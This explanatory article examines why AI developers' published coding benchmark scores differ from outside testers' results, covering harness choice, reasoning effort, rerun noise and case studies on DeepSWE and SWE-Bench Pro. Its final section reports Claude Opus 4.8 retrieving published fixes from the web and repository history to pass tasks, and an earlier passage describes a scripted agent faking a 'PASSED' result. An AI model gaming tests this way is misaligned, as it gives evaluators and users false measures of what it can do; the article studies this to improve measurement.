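# When AI developers report lower coding scores than outside testers measure

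## How coding scores are produced and what counts as underreporting

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic grader. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run new models on these benchmarks and publish the percentage of tasks each model solved, first in the launch announcement and often again in the system card, a long document describing the model's tests and risks at release. Outsiders then run the same benchmarks on the same models. Some are academics or research groups, some sell evaluations, and a few work for competitors. Their percentages rarely match the developer's exactly. In 2026, outside testers measured higher scores for some leading models than the developers had published, although readers mostly worry that developers' figures are too high.

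Those cases come from agentic benchmarks, in which a model works through a real code repository over many steps instead of answering once. These tests have far more components than a multiple-choice exam, and nearly all of those components can change the score.

### One task from start to finish

The best-known agentic coding benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (written bug reports on a project's GitHub page) from twelve popular open-source Python projects. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes one from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported a bug and suggested a possible fix, and the project later merged a slightly different fix that touched five lines. Human annotators guessed that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for this task, as they did for 39% of the benchmark. They guessed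 that only three tasks would take more than four hours.

The model gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the repair, but not the human repair or the tests that came with it. Because a language model only produces text, it also needs a harness (many papers say "scaffold"), which is software that gives it tools, instructions, memory and limits. The harness sends the model the issue and some instructions. The model responds with an action, such as a command that searches the code for a function name. The harness runs that command inside a container, a sealed-off Linux environment, and sends back the output. The model then picks its next action. Over several turns, it might open a file, write a short script that reproduces the bug, change a few lines of code and run the script again. The loop ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit.

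The model produces a patch, a list of lines added and removed. The grader applies the patch to the code and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests came with the human-written fix, and the model never saw them. They failed because of the bug and should now pass. The pass-to-pass tests come from the project's existing test suite, which the model can read and run. They passed before the patch and should still pass. A patch must pass both groups, so one that fixes the bug but breaks a single pass-to-pass test gets no credit.

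Newer benchmarks follow the same procedure with stricter controls. The company Datacurve wrote the 113 tasks of its benchmark DeepSWE from scratch, so there is no published fix for a model to have memorised. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE* documentation, the grader extracts the agent's changes as a patch and tests them in a container the agent has never touched. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) showed why this matters in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a revision of another benchmark with long tasks. They tried a scripted agent that edited no source code and only replaced the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". It got full marks when grading took place in the agent's own container.

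### What a tester has to fix first

The score is the number of solved tasks divided by the number of tasks that count. Two careful testers can run the same model on the same benchmark and get scores ten points apart, without either making a mistake, because they chose different settings.

A tester who wants to check a published figure needs the exact version of the model that produced it, and the model's name may not identify that version. In December 2024, OpenAI gave outside programmers access to a snapshot of o1 that had gone through new training since the version it had put into ChatGPT two weeks earlier, but both were called "o1" (OpenAI, 2024).

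Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before and between actions, matters at least as much. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) ran o1 on SWE-bench Verified and found that it solved 29.1% of the tasks at high effort, for about $1,400, and 21.0% at low effort, for about $400. A tester on a budget could easily pick the cheaper setting and report an accurate score that is eight points lower than the model achieves at high effort. The setting can also fail to reach the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, found that one cloud provider never received the effort setting for an open OpenAI model when requests came through an intermediary, so all three levels performed the same.

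Scores also depend on limits on time and on tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a setup that allows two million fresh tokens and twenty million cached tokens per task, and only models stuck in a loop tend to reach the limit. Tighter limits can lower scores. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that one mid-sized model lost 8 to 9 points in a harness that did not continue its answers after they hit the output cap.

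The number of attempts needs more care, because it comes in under several names. Most coding scores are pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, averaged over tasks. If a tester runs each of N tasks m times and task i succeeds cᵢ times, then

pass@1 = (1/N) · Σ (cᵢ / m).

Averaging a score over more runs makes the estimate steadier without changing its expected value. OpenAI averaged four tries per task for its models o3 and o4-mini, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it is always at least as high as pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report that a coding model solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts. Comparing one tester's pass@1 with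 another's pass@5 will therefore show a large gap even if the model performs the same in both tests.

Bjarnason and colleagues also measured what happens when nobody changes anything. They ran each of their setups ten times. The best and worst run of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with a typical standard deviation around 1.5. Two testers who each run the benchmark once should therefore expect to disagree by a couple of points, and a difference of four would be unremarkable. Smaller benchmarks are noisier, but repeats make up for it: four runs of DeepSWE's 113 tasks come to 452 attempts, nearly as many as one pass through SWE-bench Verified, so the run-to-run noise should be about as large. (The models in that experiment solved between a sixth and two thirds of the tasks. A model that solves nearly everything has less room to vary.)

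Network access can invalidate a score because the bugs and their fixes are public. In early runs with internet access, Liu and Han found that 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and disabled access. Epoch AI also blocks the network, and it deletes the repository history that postdates the issue because it also contains the fix.

Testers also leave out some tasks because they need a web service that has changed or software versions that no longer install together. OpenAI used a fixed subset of 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Epoch AI uses 484. Epoch AI calculated that its exclusions would change the score of one small OpenAI model only from 59.9% to 59.8%, and could shift a result by at most 3.2 points in the worst case.

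Crashes are harder to score. According to Epoch AI, the DeepSWE leaderboard counts an agent that runs out of time as a failure but excludes errors by the company serving the model. Suppose a model solves 80 of 113 tasks and server errors interrupt five others. Its score is 74.1% if those five are excluded and 70.8% if they count as failures. Refusals make this choice even harder. When a safety filter blocks a request in the middle of a task, a tester can defensibly record a failure, discard the task, or use a fallback, which hands the request to another, usually weaker, model.

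The memory and processing power of the test machines also add noise to scores, and some benchmark tasks are broken. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

### How far the harness moves a score

Epoch AI considers the harness the most influential choice a tester makes in setting up an agentic benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, it found that switching harnesses changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 points and that of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. A chart accompanying the analysis, reproduced in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, shows scores from roughly 55% to 72% across three harnesses, a wider range than many model generations have covered.

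Leaderboards show even larger spreads. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected the entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The model scored 58.0% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and 79.8% in another company's harness. They conclude that a benchmark score should be attributed to the whole system, not to the model alone. That is right, but harness makers compete on that leaderboard, so some of the 22-point difference may come from tuning to the test.

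Liu and Han's experiment is the best corrective, because they compared each change of harness with a plain rerun. They put seven models through Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On a set of 447 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points when averaged over four models. The large effects showed up in particular pairings, and they pointed in both directions. OpenCode was the harness that cost one Qwen model 8 to 9 points; with a DeepSeek model on the 45 hardest tasks, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14. (On 45 tasks, 14 points is six or seven tasks.)

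These results do not contradict Epoch AI's. The 11 and 15 points are the largest differences for two models from 2025, and Epoch AI notes that harnesses matter more for weaker models. But the results do mean that nobody can predict a model's score in one harness by adding a standard correction, such as five points, to its score in another.

### Why testers give every model the same simple harness

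One way to make scores comparable is to run every model in the same harness. The usual choice is mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple public harness. It gives the model only a command line, with no file editor, search tool or planning module. Its main component has fewer than 100 lines of code, according to SWE-bench (2025).

Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, used mini-SWE-agent for nearly every entry on its SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. An elaborate harness does part of the work for the model, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page explains that a minimal one leaves that work to the model. The SWE-bench team gives much the same reason and adds that it does not tune the configuration to raise scores. Datacurve also produced all its DeepSWE leaderboard scores with mini-SWE-agent, even though its software can run Claude Code and several other products directly. The alternative is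 to rank entries by model name and either omit the harness or let each entrant pick the one that makes its model look best, a practice that *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) criticizes in leaderboards generally.

A score from a bare command-line loop describes a setup that few programmers use. Epoch AI accepts a standard harness for comparing models but thinks that measuring the most a model can do requires leading products such as Claude Code. Developers also train their models with particular tools in mind, so a harness without those tools may disadvantage one company's model more than another's. On long tasks, mini-SWE-agent never condenses the conversation, so an attempt stops once the history exceeds what the model can read at one time. The harness also changes over time, and the SWE-bench team warns that results from versions 1.x and 2.x are not necessarily comparable.

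Although mini-SWE-agent is crude, it often doesn't produce low scores. When Vals AI ran two models in several harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, both models scored highest with mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Harness | Score | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | 9 min 27 s | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | 2 min 15 s | $0.67 |
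| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | 7 min 6 s | $1.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex (OpenAI's product) | 76.4% | 1 min 49 s | $0.65 |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory (third-party product) | 76.2% | 6 min 50 s | $1.13 |

The last two columns give reason for caution. The models spent about a quarter as long in Claude Code and Codex as in the plain harness, so they may have run at a lower reasoning effort, which Vals AI does not list for those runs. Lower effort cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.5 took almost as long in Factory as in the plain harness and did no better than in Codex. Still, an outside tester with a plain harness can evidently get higher scores from a model than its developer's own product does.

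### The gap, and what it takes to call it deliberate

With these settings in view, the comparison itself is simple. The reported score is the one a developer publishes for its own model. The outside score is one that anybody else measures for the same model on the same benchmark. The gap is the difference in percentage points:

gap = outside score − reported score.

The gap is the outside tester's score minus the developer's reported score. If a developer reports 70% and an outside tester measures 74%, the gap is +4 percentage points. "Underreporting" here means any positive gap, whatever its cause. The gap is negative when the developer reports the higher score.

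An outside score depends on the tester's own harness, limits and chance errors, so it can't be treated as the true value against which to judge the developer's. In February 2026, Epoch AI overhauled its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and reran key models, and their scores rose significantly. This raised each model's outside score relative to its developer's score, though no developer had revised anything. The tester's identity also matters, because a competitor may prefer a low score, while a neutral tester has little reason to favour a particular result.

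People who point to a positive gap can mean three different things. They may mean only that the developer's score is lower than the outside tester's. Comparing the two published scores is enough to check this, provided they are for the same model version and benchmark edition.

A claim of underreporting may mean that the developer's figure is lower under the same conditions. Showing this takes much more than finding a lower figure. The harness, effort, limits, attempts and rules for crashes must all match, and the difference must be too large for reruns to explain. Developers seldom publish enough detail to confirm a full match, so one can often show that a particular setting differed but only rarely that everything was equal.

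People may also use "underreporting" to mean that a developer published a low figure on purpose. Comparing scores cannot establish this, however large the gap, because the claim is about what people at the company knew and intended. Evidence could be an internal result at the same settings that the company held back, or testimony from someone who took part in the decision. A developer that chooses a strict setup also does so on purpose, but it isn't hiding anything if it describes the setup openly.

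### The usual expectation, and the case of o1

Most readers expect a negative gap, where outside testers measure lower scores than the developer reports. Companies want to look good, but there are also technical reasons to expect this. A developer knows which tools its model handles best and can choose a harness to suit. An outsider testing on launch day uses a general-purpose setup and sends requests through services that may still be faulty. Epoch AI says that bugs and instability at the companies serving the models are the biggest source of evaluation errors, and that new models are affected most. Truncated answers and rejected requests lower the model's score unless someone notices them.

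The standard example is o1. OpenAI reported 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified for the December 2024 snapshot. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Alejandro Cuadron, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the benchmark independently and got about 30%, roughly 19 points lower. OpenAI had used Agentless, a harness that leads the model through a fixed sequence of steps, while Cuadron used OpenHands, which lets the model choose each step. Cuadron suspected that the fixed sequence raised the scores of models that had memorized known solutions, but the two scores alone are not enough to test this.

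A third result, from January 2025, complicates the example. The co-founder of Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, got 64.6% from o1 on the same benchmark. The setup used a custom harness, ran five attempts in parallel at high reasoning effort, and then selected the best one. By that figure, OpenAI had underreported o1 by almost 16 points. Neither this comparison nor the earlier one held the conditions equal, and the Weights & Biases result came from a vendor promoting its own tools after 977 rounds of testing.

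The o1 episode explains where the suspicion of inflated scores comes from, but it is too old to be good evidence about whether developers report higher or lower scores than outside testers for models released now. By September 2026, Vals AI had measured Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent, and had stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores had clustered near the top. OpenAI had already dropped the benchmark in February. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in training data.

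## Claude Opus 5 on DeepSWE: 68.8% reported, 73.6% measured

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 2026, it reported that the model solved 68.8% of DeepSWE, Datacurve's benchmark of long programming tasks. Datacurve's public leaderboard lists the same model at 73.6%. This 4.8-point gap is harder to dismiss than the gaps around o1, because both parties used the same benchmark version and reasoning effort, and Datacurve publishes most of its rules. Contamination can't explain the gap, because both parties tested the same model and leaked answers would raise both scores.

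Datacurve makes training data for programming and related fields and does not compete with Anthropic. AI developers are its likely customers, and it helps some of them track their models on DeepSWE. Those ties give it no obvious reason to favour Anthropic in particular. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led by sixteen points when the benchmark launched in May 2026, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*.

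### How DeepSWE works

At the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2026, James Shi, a founding engineer at Datacurve, said the benchmark's original tasks come from contributors who compete on a company platform. Many of them maintain the projects they write tasks for. They produced 113 tasks for 91 open-source repositories in TypeScript, JavaScript, Python, Go and Rust. Most repositories have only one task, so a model gains little from knowing one project unusually well.

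The task descriptions average 2,158 characters, less than half the length of those in SWE-Bench Pro, but the reference solutions average 668 lines, about five times as many as in SWE-Bench Pro. A model's solution changes seven files on average.

In one of Shi's examples, the task is to let a program call "hooks", small functions that users plug in. The request covers both hooks that finish immediately and hooks that finish later. A Claude model may implement only the first kind, in which case the attempt earns no credit. Shi's team found similar omissions in about two-thirds of the Claude attempts it examined.

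Each task has a hand-written checker that runs the finished code and checks its behaviour. For the hook task, a checker could plug in one function of each kind and confirm that both had run by the time the call ended. The model can give its internal functions any names and put them in any file.

Checkers can be faulty too. Soon after the launch, *Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) ran all 113 reference solutions through their own checkers. All of them failed at first because Kim's machine lacked a software plug-in. After Kim installed it, four still failed, even when Kim reran each one alone. Kim could not tell whether the cause was a broken task, an unreliable test or software that had changed since Datacurve built the test environments.

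In June, Datacurve released version 1.1, which both Anthropic and the leaderboard used for Opus 5. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), the company removed unreliable tests and fixed software dependencies that had changed in some tasks. The grader now records every test by name, so an agent that deletes a test gets a missing result instead of a pass.

Datacurve runs a model through the whole set four times (452 attempts) at a given effort level, without internet access, and publishes the pass@1 score on the leaderboard. Epoch AI republishes the results and lists each effort level of a model as a separate entry. Few outsiders will repeat the runs to check one score because they are expensive. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, cost an average of $21.63 per task at maximum effort, or nearly $10,000 for four runs of the set.

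### Where the two figures come from

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports a DeepSWE score of 68.8%, averaged over five trials at maximum effort. The score appears in the summary table and in a short section on DeepSWE.

Datacurve's 73.6% is also a maximum-effort score, and two competitors published nearly the same number in their launch tables in early September. Google listed 74.0% for Opus 5, according to a transcription by Agentpedia, and *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) found that Google took its rivals' DeepSWE scores from Datacurve's leaderboard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 73.7%. The differences look like rounding. The leaderboard page shows whole percentages, which would explain Google's 74.0%, and 333 successes in 452 attempts come to 73.67%, which rounds to 73.7% and truncates to 73.6%.

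Anthropic charted Opus 5's score at each effort level. The scores range from 57.7% at low effort to 68.8% at maximum, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a page that tracks published scores and their origins. Datacurve's score is higher than all of them, so the gap doesn't come from Anthropic publishing a score from a weaker setting.

In Anthropic's own summary table, Opus 5 is third of four models at 68.8%, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 72.7% and Fable 5 at 69.7%, and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 59.0%. It would be first at 73.6%. Datacurve had published 59% for Opus 4.8 and 70% for Fable 5 in June, so Anthropic probably took those two scores from the leaderboard and ran only Opus 5 itself. It would be stranger if Anthropic had run all three, because its results would then match Datacurve's for the two earlier models but not for Opus 5.

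Although a company that wanted to impress readers would not choose to come third, this is weak evidence of what anyone at Anthropic knew, because Datacurve may not have tested Opus 5 by launch day.

### Which conditions match

| Condition | Anthropic's run | Datacurve's run |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Model | Final version, with safeguards | Public version |
| Harness | Not named | mini-SWE-agent |
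| Reasoning effort | Maximum | Maximum |
| Attempts | 5 per task, 565 in all | 4 per task, 452 in all |
| Context window | At most 1 million tokens | Overflow counts as a failure |
| Time limit | Not stated | Running out counts as a failure |
| Crashes | Not stated | Provider and infrastructure errors don't count |
| Refusals | Not stated | Not stated |
| Machines | Not stated | Modal, a cloud service |

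The version and effort match, and the extra attempt per task makes Anthropic's average slightly steadier without raising or lowering it. But half of the rows have no entry for Anthropic, and any of those conditions could have changed the score.

The harness is the most important missing entry. Anthropic did not name the one it used for DeepSWE, though the same system card says it used mini-SWE-agent for another benchmark, FrontierBench. According to notes collected by LLM Reference, Google, MiniMax and Meituan ran models on DeepSWE with mini-SWE-agent, Moonshot used Claude Code, and Alibaba's Qwen team tried both and published the higher result. If Anthropic used Claude Code, a lower score would not be surprising, because Vals AI's score for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified was 2.8 points lower with Claude Code than with mini-SWE-agent. However, that comparison involved a different model and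 benchmark, and the difference was smaller than the one here.

Datacurve has tried to show that its choice of harness makes little difference. It compared mini-SWE-agent with the developers' own products and reported that mini-SWE-agent did as well or better. But the comparison covered only ten tasks, all from SWE-Bench Pro, so a single task changes a score by ten points. Kim also points out that each pairing ran once and came without error bars.

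Time limits could affect the scores even if both parties used the same ones. Every DeepSWE task comes with a file that sets its limits, so a tester who runs the published tasks starts with Datacurve's values. How much a model gets done in that time depends on the machines and on how busy the company serving the model is. Datacurve stopped publishing run times for this reason. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 took an average of 120 steps per task, so delays could add up.

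Crashes could also explain the gap if Anthropic counted them as failures, which Datacurve does not. If the model otherwise succeeded 73.6% of the time, 6.5% of attempts, or about 37 of 565, would have to crash to bring the score down to 68.8%. That rate is possible, but high for a company testing its own model on its own systems.

Safety filters probably account for less. On FrontierBench, Anthropic's filters blocked requests in 4% of Opus 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 took over as the fallback. The same rate on DeepSWE would cost only about 0.6 points, because Opus 4.8 solves 59% of the tasks itself. It would cost 2.9 points if every affected attempt counted as a failure. Datacurve's runs presumably met the same filters, so even that would open a gap only if the two parties scored refusals differently. (Filters matter much more for Fable 5 and its successor.)

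Anthropic does not mention a leaderboard score for Opus 5 in the card's DeepSWE section. Five weeks later, it commented on the benchmark's grading in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Its staff had read failed attempts by Fable 5.1 and found that the model sometimes did more than an ambiguous task required, such as checking inputs and raising errors. The hidden tests, which are often written for one particular solution, then rejected work that Anthropic considered equally valid or better.

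The complaint is plausible. If it is right, the tests fall short of Datacurve's aim of accepting any solution that behaves correctly, and this may well explain why Claude models score lower on DeepSWE than Anthropic thinks they should. But it cannot by itself explain the gap between the two scores, because Datacurve grades with the same tests, so an overly thorough solution would fail in both evaluations. The complaint could help explain the gap only if something in Anthropic's setup, such as longer instructions, made the model more thorough than it is in mini-SWE-agent.

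### How much of the gap could be chance

The first thing to work out is how far two runs with the same setup would drift apart by luck. The usual shortcut treats every attempt as an independent draw with the same chance of success, p. With n attempts, the standard error of the score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error is √(0.736 × 0.264 / 452), or 2.1 points, for Datacurve's run and 1.9 points for Anthropic's, which had 565 attempts. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(2.1² + 1.9²), or 2.8 points, and the gap of 4.8 points is 1.7 times as large. If the two runs differed only by chance, a gap at least that big in either direction would occur about 9% of the time, so most researchers would not call this a clear difference.

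But the shortcut overstates the noise, because the attempts do not all have the same chance of success. Both parties used the same 113 tasks, some of which are easy for Opus 5 and others nearly hopeless. In an extreme case, the model would always solve 83 of the tasks and never solve the other 30. Two testers with the same setup would then get 73.5% on every run, but the formula would still give a standard error of 2.1 points.

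Written out, with pᵢ for the model's chance of solving task i, the formula's variance has two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ across tasks.

The first part is the luck of individual attempts, which changes with every rerun. The second comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. These differences are the same for both testers, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, and the comparison should include only the first part.

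Rerun noise makes up roughly half of the variance the formula predicts, or a little less, based on repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues. For a model that solves half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the formula gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points between single runs, while they typically measured about 1.5. Squaring both figures to compare variances gives the estimate. Evidence from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, also suggests that rerun noise is limited. Anthropic reports that a given model solved two-thirds of the tasks there either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time, and that most of the uncertainty in the scores came from the tasks, with little from rerunning them.

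If half is also about right for DeepSWE, the standard error of the difference falls from 2.8 to 2.0 points. The gap is then 2.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 point to almost 9. So the two setups probably differed in some way that affected the score, but the effect could be much smaller than 4.8 points.

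The half is borrowed from other models on another benchmark. It could be replaced with a measured value, since a Stanford database contains 36,289 task-by-task results from Datacurve's benchmark, covering 68 model configurations. For now, the leaderboard's own intervals offer a check. In June they ranged from ±1 to ±6 points, with ±2 for Opus 4.8 and ±4 for Fable 5 at maximum effort. Halving the variance gives about ±3 for Opus 5, which is in the middle of that range. (Four runs are too few to estimate a spread well, so it is no surprise that the intervals vary so much.)

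An estimate of how well Opus 5 would do on a new set of similar tasks has to count the differences in difficulty between tasks in full, because the new set might be easier or harder. The standard error of a single DeepSWE score then rises to about 3.3 points, more than the shortcut gives. This larger figure is the right one for judging how good the model is, but not for deciding whether two testers disagree.

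Datacurve's move from version 1 to version 1.1 shows how much scores can shift when the setup changes. Version 1.1 kept the same tasks but used a new grading setup and repaired some tests. Across the ten configurations scored on both versions, the typical change was just under 3 points. Opus 4.8 at maximum effort changed by 0.8 points, while GPT-5.5 at medium effort gained 6.0 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 9.1. Two of the ten changes were larger than the 4.8-point gap for Opus 5, even though one company ran both versions and was trying to keep them comparable. Modest differences in setup, combined with rerun noise, can produce a gap this large.

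### Whether other launches show the same gap

Other developers' reported scores are within one point of Datacurve's, so Datacurve's setup probably didn't raise every model's score. OpenAI reported 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, choosing the best result at any effort level, and LLM Reference lists a Datacurve score of 74.1% for the same model at extra-high effort. Some sources instead give a Datacurve score of 73.2% for Astra, probably from the maximum-effort entry, which is 0.9 points below OpenAI's figure. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google reported 73.7% and Datacurve measured 73.8%. OpenAI's July figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, 72.7%, also appears unchanged in Google's table of leaderboard scores.

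OpenAI's reported scores for two models appear to match the leaderboard to the decimal. With the rerun noise estimated above, two separate sets of 452 attempts would end with exactly the same number of successes only about once in 25 tries. OpenAI may have published Datacurve's results, or the two companies may have shared runs. OpenAI says only that its GPT evaluations used its research environment or its public API, which would fit either explanation. If the scores do come from the same attempts, we can't use them to compare OpenAI's own testing with Datacurve's.

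Gemini 3.8 Flash may be a better control. Google ran DeepSWE on a later model, Gemini 4 Argon, using mini-SWE-agent and the highest thinking level. If it tested 3.8 Flash the same way, then it used Datacurve's harness and got within a tenth of a point of Datacurve's score, though a match that close also took some luck. That would make an undisclosed difference in Anthropic's setup a more likely cause of the Opus 5 gap than anything unusual about the leaderboard.

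There is also a selection problem, because people noticed Opus 5 for its large gap. LLM Reference tracks 32 models on DeepSWE. If only ten of them had separately measured developer and outside scores, luck would produce at least one gap this unusual about one time in six. The largest of several gaps is usually partly due to luck, so repeating both Opus 5 runs would probably show a smaller gap.

Three other tests of agents working at a command line allow a further check, because Anthropic published its own scores next to outside scores for them in its July and September system cards. Anthropic ran FrontierBench with mini-SWE-agent and the other two tests with Claude Code, which their public leaderboards also used for Claude models.

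| Benchmark | Model | Anthropic's score | Outside score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierBench v0.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 44.4% | 43.3% | −1.1 |
| FrontierBench v0.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 33.7% | 33.8% | +0.1 |
| FrontierBench v0.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.7% | 21.1% | +2.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 52.3% | 51.8% | −0.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Fable 5 | 42.0% | 44.5% | +2.5 |
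| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 29.0% | 30.0% | +1.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 24.7% | 21.4% | −3.3 |

The average gap is +0.2 points, and for Opus 5 alone it is slightly negative. Anthropic reasonably describes the four differences on the two Terminal-Bench tests as within the noise. So Anthropic does not generally measure its models lower than outsiders do, and the lower score for Opus 5 seems specific to DeepSWE. Anthropic's September section on DeepSWE does not make a similar comparison with the leaderboard.

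We can't tell whether the gap recurs with later Anthropic models, because they lack a second score. Anthropic reported 67.4% for Fable 5.1 in September. OpenAI's launch table a few days later lists the same figure, although its score for Opus 5 is close to Datacurve's, not Anthropic's. OpenAI presumably had no leaderboard score for Fable 5.1 to use.

Fable 5.1's 67.4% is lower than the 69.7% in Anthropic's July table for the older Fable 5. If the older figure came from Datacurve and the newer one from Anthropic, a lower-scoring setup at Anthropic would explain the apparent decline. But Fable 5.1 may actually be a little worse at this kind of test. The company Cursor measured it 2.9 points above Fable 5 on its own coding benchmark, but it scored 2.6 points below Fable 5 on the main set of FrontierCode, a benchmark that penalises unrequested changes. Anthropic's complaint about overly thorough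 solutions on DeepSWE fits the FrontierCode result.

Fable 5.2 launched in November with a reported score of 74.3%, which the newsletter thezvi also lists. Anthropic again averaged five of its own trials and did not name the harness. The Datacurve scores that LLM Reference cites date from September 22, before the launch, so they don't include Fable 5.2. The reported score rules out a fault in Anthropic's setup that keeps every model below 70%, but it doesn't show whether Datacurve would measure 74% or 79%.

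The 4.8-point gap is equivalent to between five and six of the 113 tasks. Datacurve lets anyone browse the attempts behind its scores. If Anthropic published its attempts too, comparing the two sets would reveal more about the cause of the gap than another pair of total scores. If Opus 5 always solved a few tasks on Datacurve's machines and never on Anthropic's, the test environment would be the first cause to suspect. If Anthropic's extra failures were spread thinly over dozens of tasks, the harness would be a more likely cause, unless many of the attempts had run out of time.

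## Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro: a higher outside score and copied answers

The gap is much larger for Claude Opus 4.8, the model before Opus 5, mainly because it looked up published answers during the outside test. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, it reported that the model solved 69.2% of SWE-Bench Pro. Cursor, which sells a code editor and a competing coding model called Composer, ran the benchmark's 731 public tasks and measured 87.1%, a gap of 17.9 points. Cursor examined the transcripts and concluded that Opus 4.8 had looked up the published fix in most of its passing attempts. After Cursor sealed the repository history and restricted internet access, the score fell to 73.0%. Cursor's 87.1% is therefore a worse measure of what the model can do than Anthropic's 69.2%.

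### A benchmark with its answers on GitHub

Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, built SWE-Bench Pro as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Scale keeps 858 in reserve, and another 276 come from startups' private code. Developers and outside testers normally use the other 731, which are public.

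Scale made these tasks by searching the histories of open-source projects for changes that fixed a bug or added a feature and made new tests pass. Human experts then wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements for each change. A typical solution changes more than 100 lines across about four files.

Scale chose projects with copyleft licences, which put legal conditions on reuse of the code, because it hoped AI developers would avoid training on them. But a licence doesn't stop a model from looking up an answer during the test. The finished fix for every public task is online, and the original test containers also held each project's later history, including the fix, so a model could find the answer without using the network.

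### How Cursor measured the copying

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor audited the transcripts and then reran the benchmark under stricter conditions. Cursor built an agent to read 731 transcripts from Opus 4.8 at maximum effort and judge whether the model had retrieved the known fix or worked one out. The agent saw the task and everything the model did, but not whether the attempt passed, so the result could not sway its verdict.

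The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix. In 57% of all attempts, Opus 4.8 found the fix or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository history. Jain does not name the language model behind the auditor or give an error rate, so nobody outside Cursor can tell how many of the auditor's verdicts were wrong.

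In one transcript from the related benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual, the model worked on a task drawn from a 2019 bug report about jq, a tool for processing data. It tried to reproduce the bug, but the test machine's copy of jq was newer than the fix and worked correctly. The model inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

For the rerun, Cursor replaced the repository history with a single snapshot of the code before the model started, and restored the history only for grading. It also blocked network access, except for downloads from approved package registries, the public sites that distribute software libraries. Jain calls the two setups the "standard" and "strict" harness but does not identify the underlying software.

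Opus 4.8 lost 14.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, lost 20.7, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%. This makes the experiment more credible. Cursor competes with Anthropic and might like to see Opus 4.8 score lower, but sealing widened Opus 4.8's lead over Composer from 12.4 points to 19.0. (Cursor does have another interest here, because it promotes its own benchmark, CursorBench, which uses private code.)

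The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor saw the same pattern on SWE-bench Multilingual. With both models at maximum effort, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard harness but by only 6.0 in the strict one. Opus 4.8 also lost more at higher reasoning effort, dropping between 3.8 and 5.2 points at the three lower settings and 8.2 and 9.1 points at the two highest.

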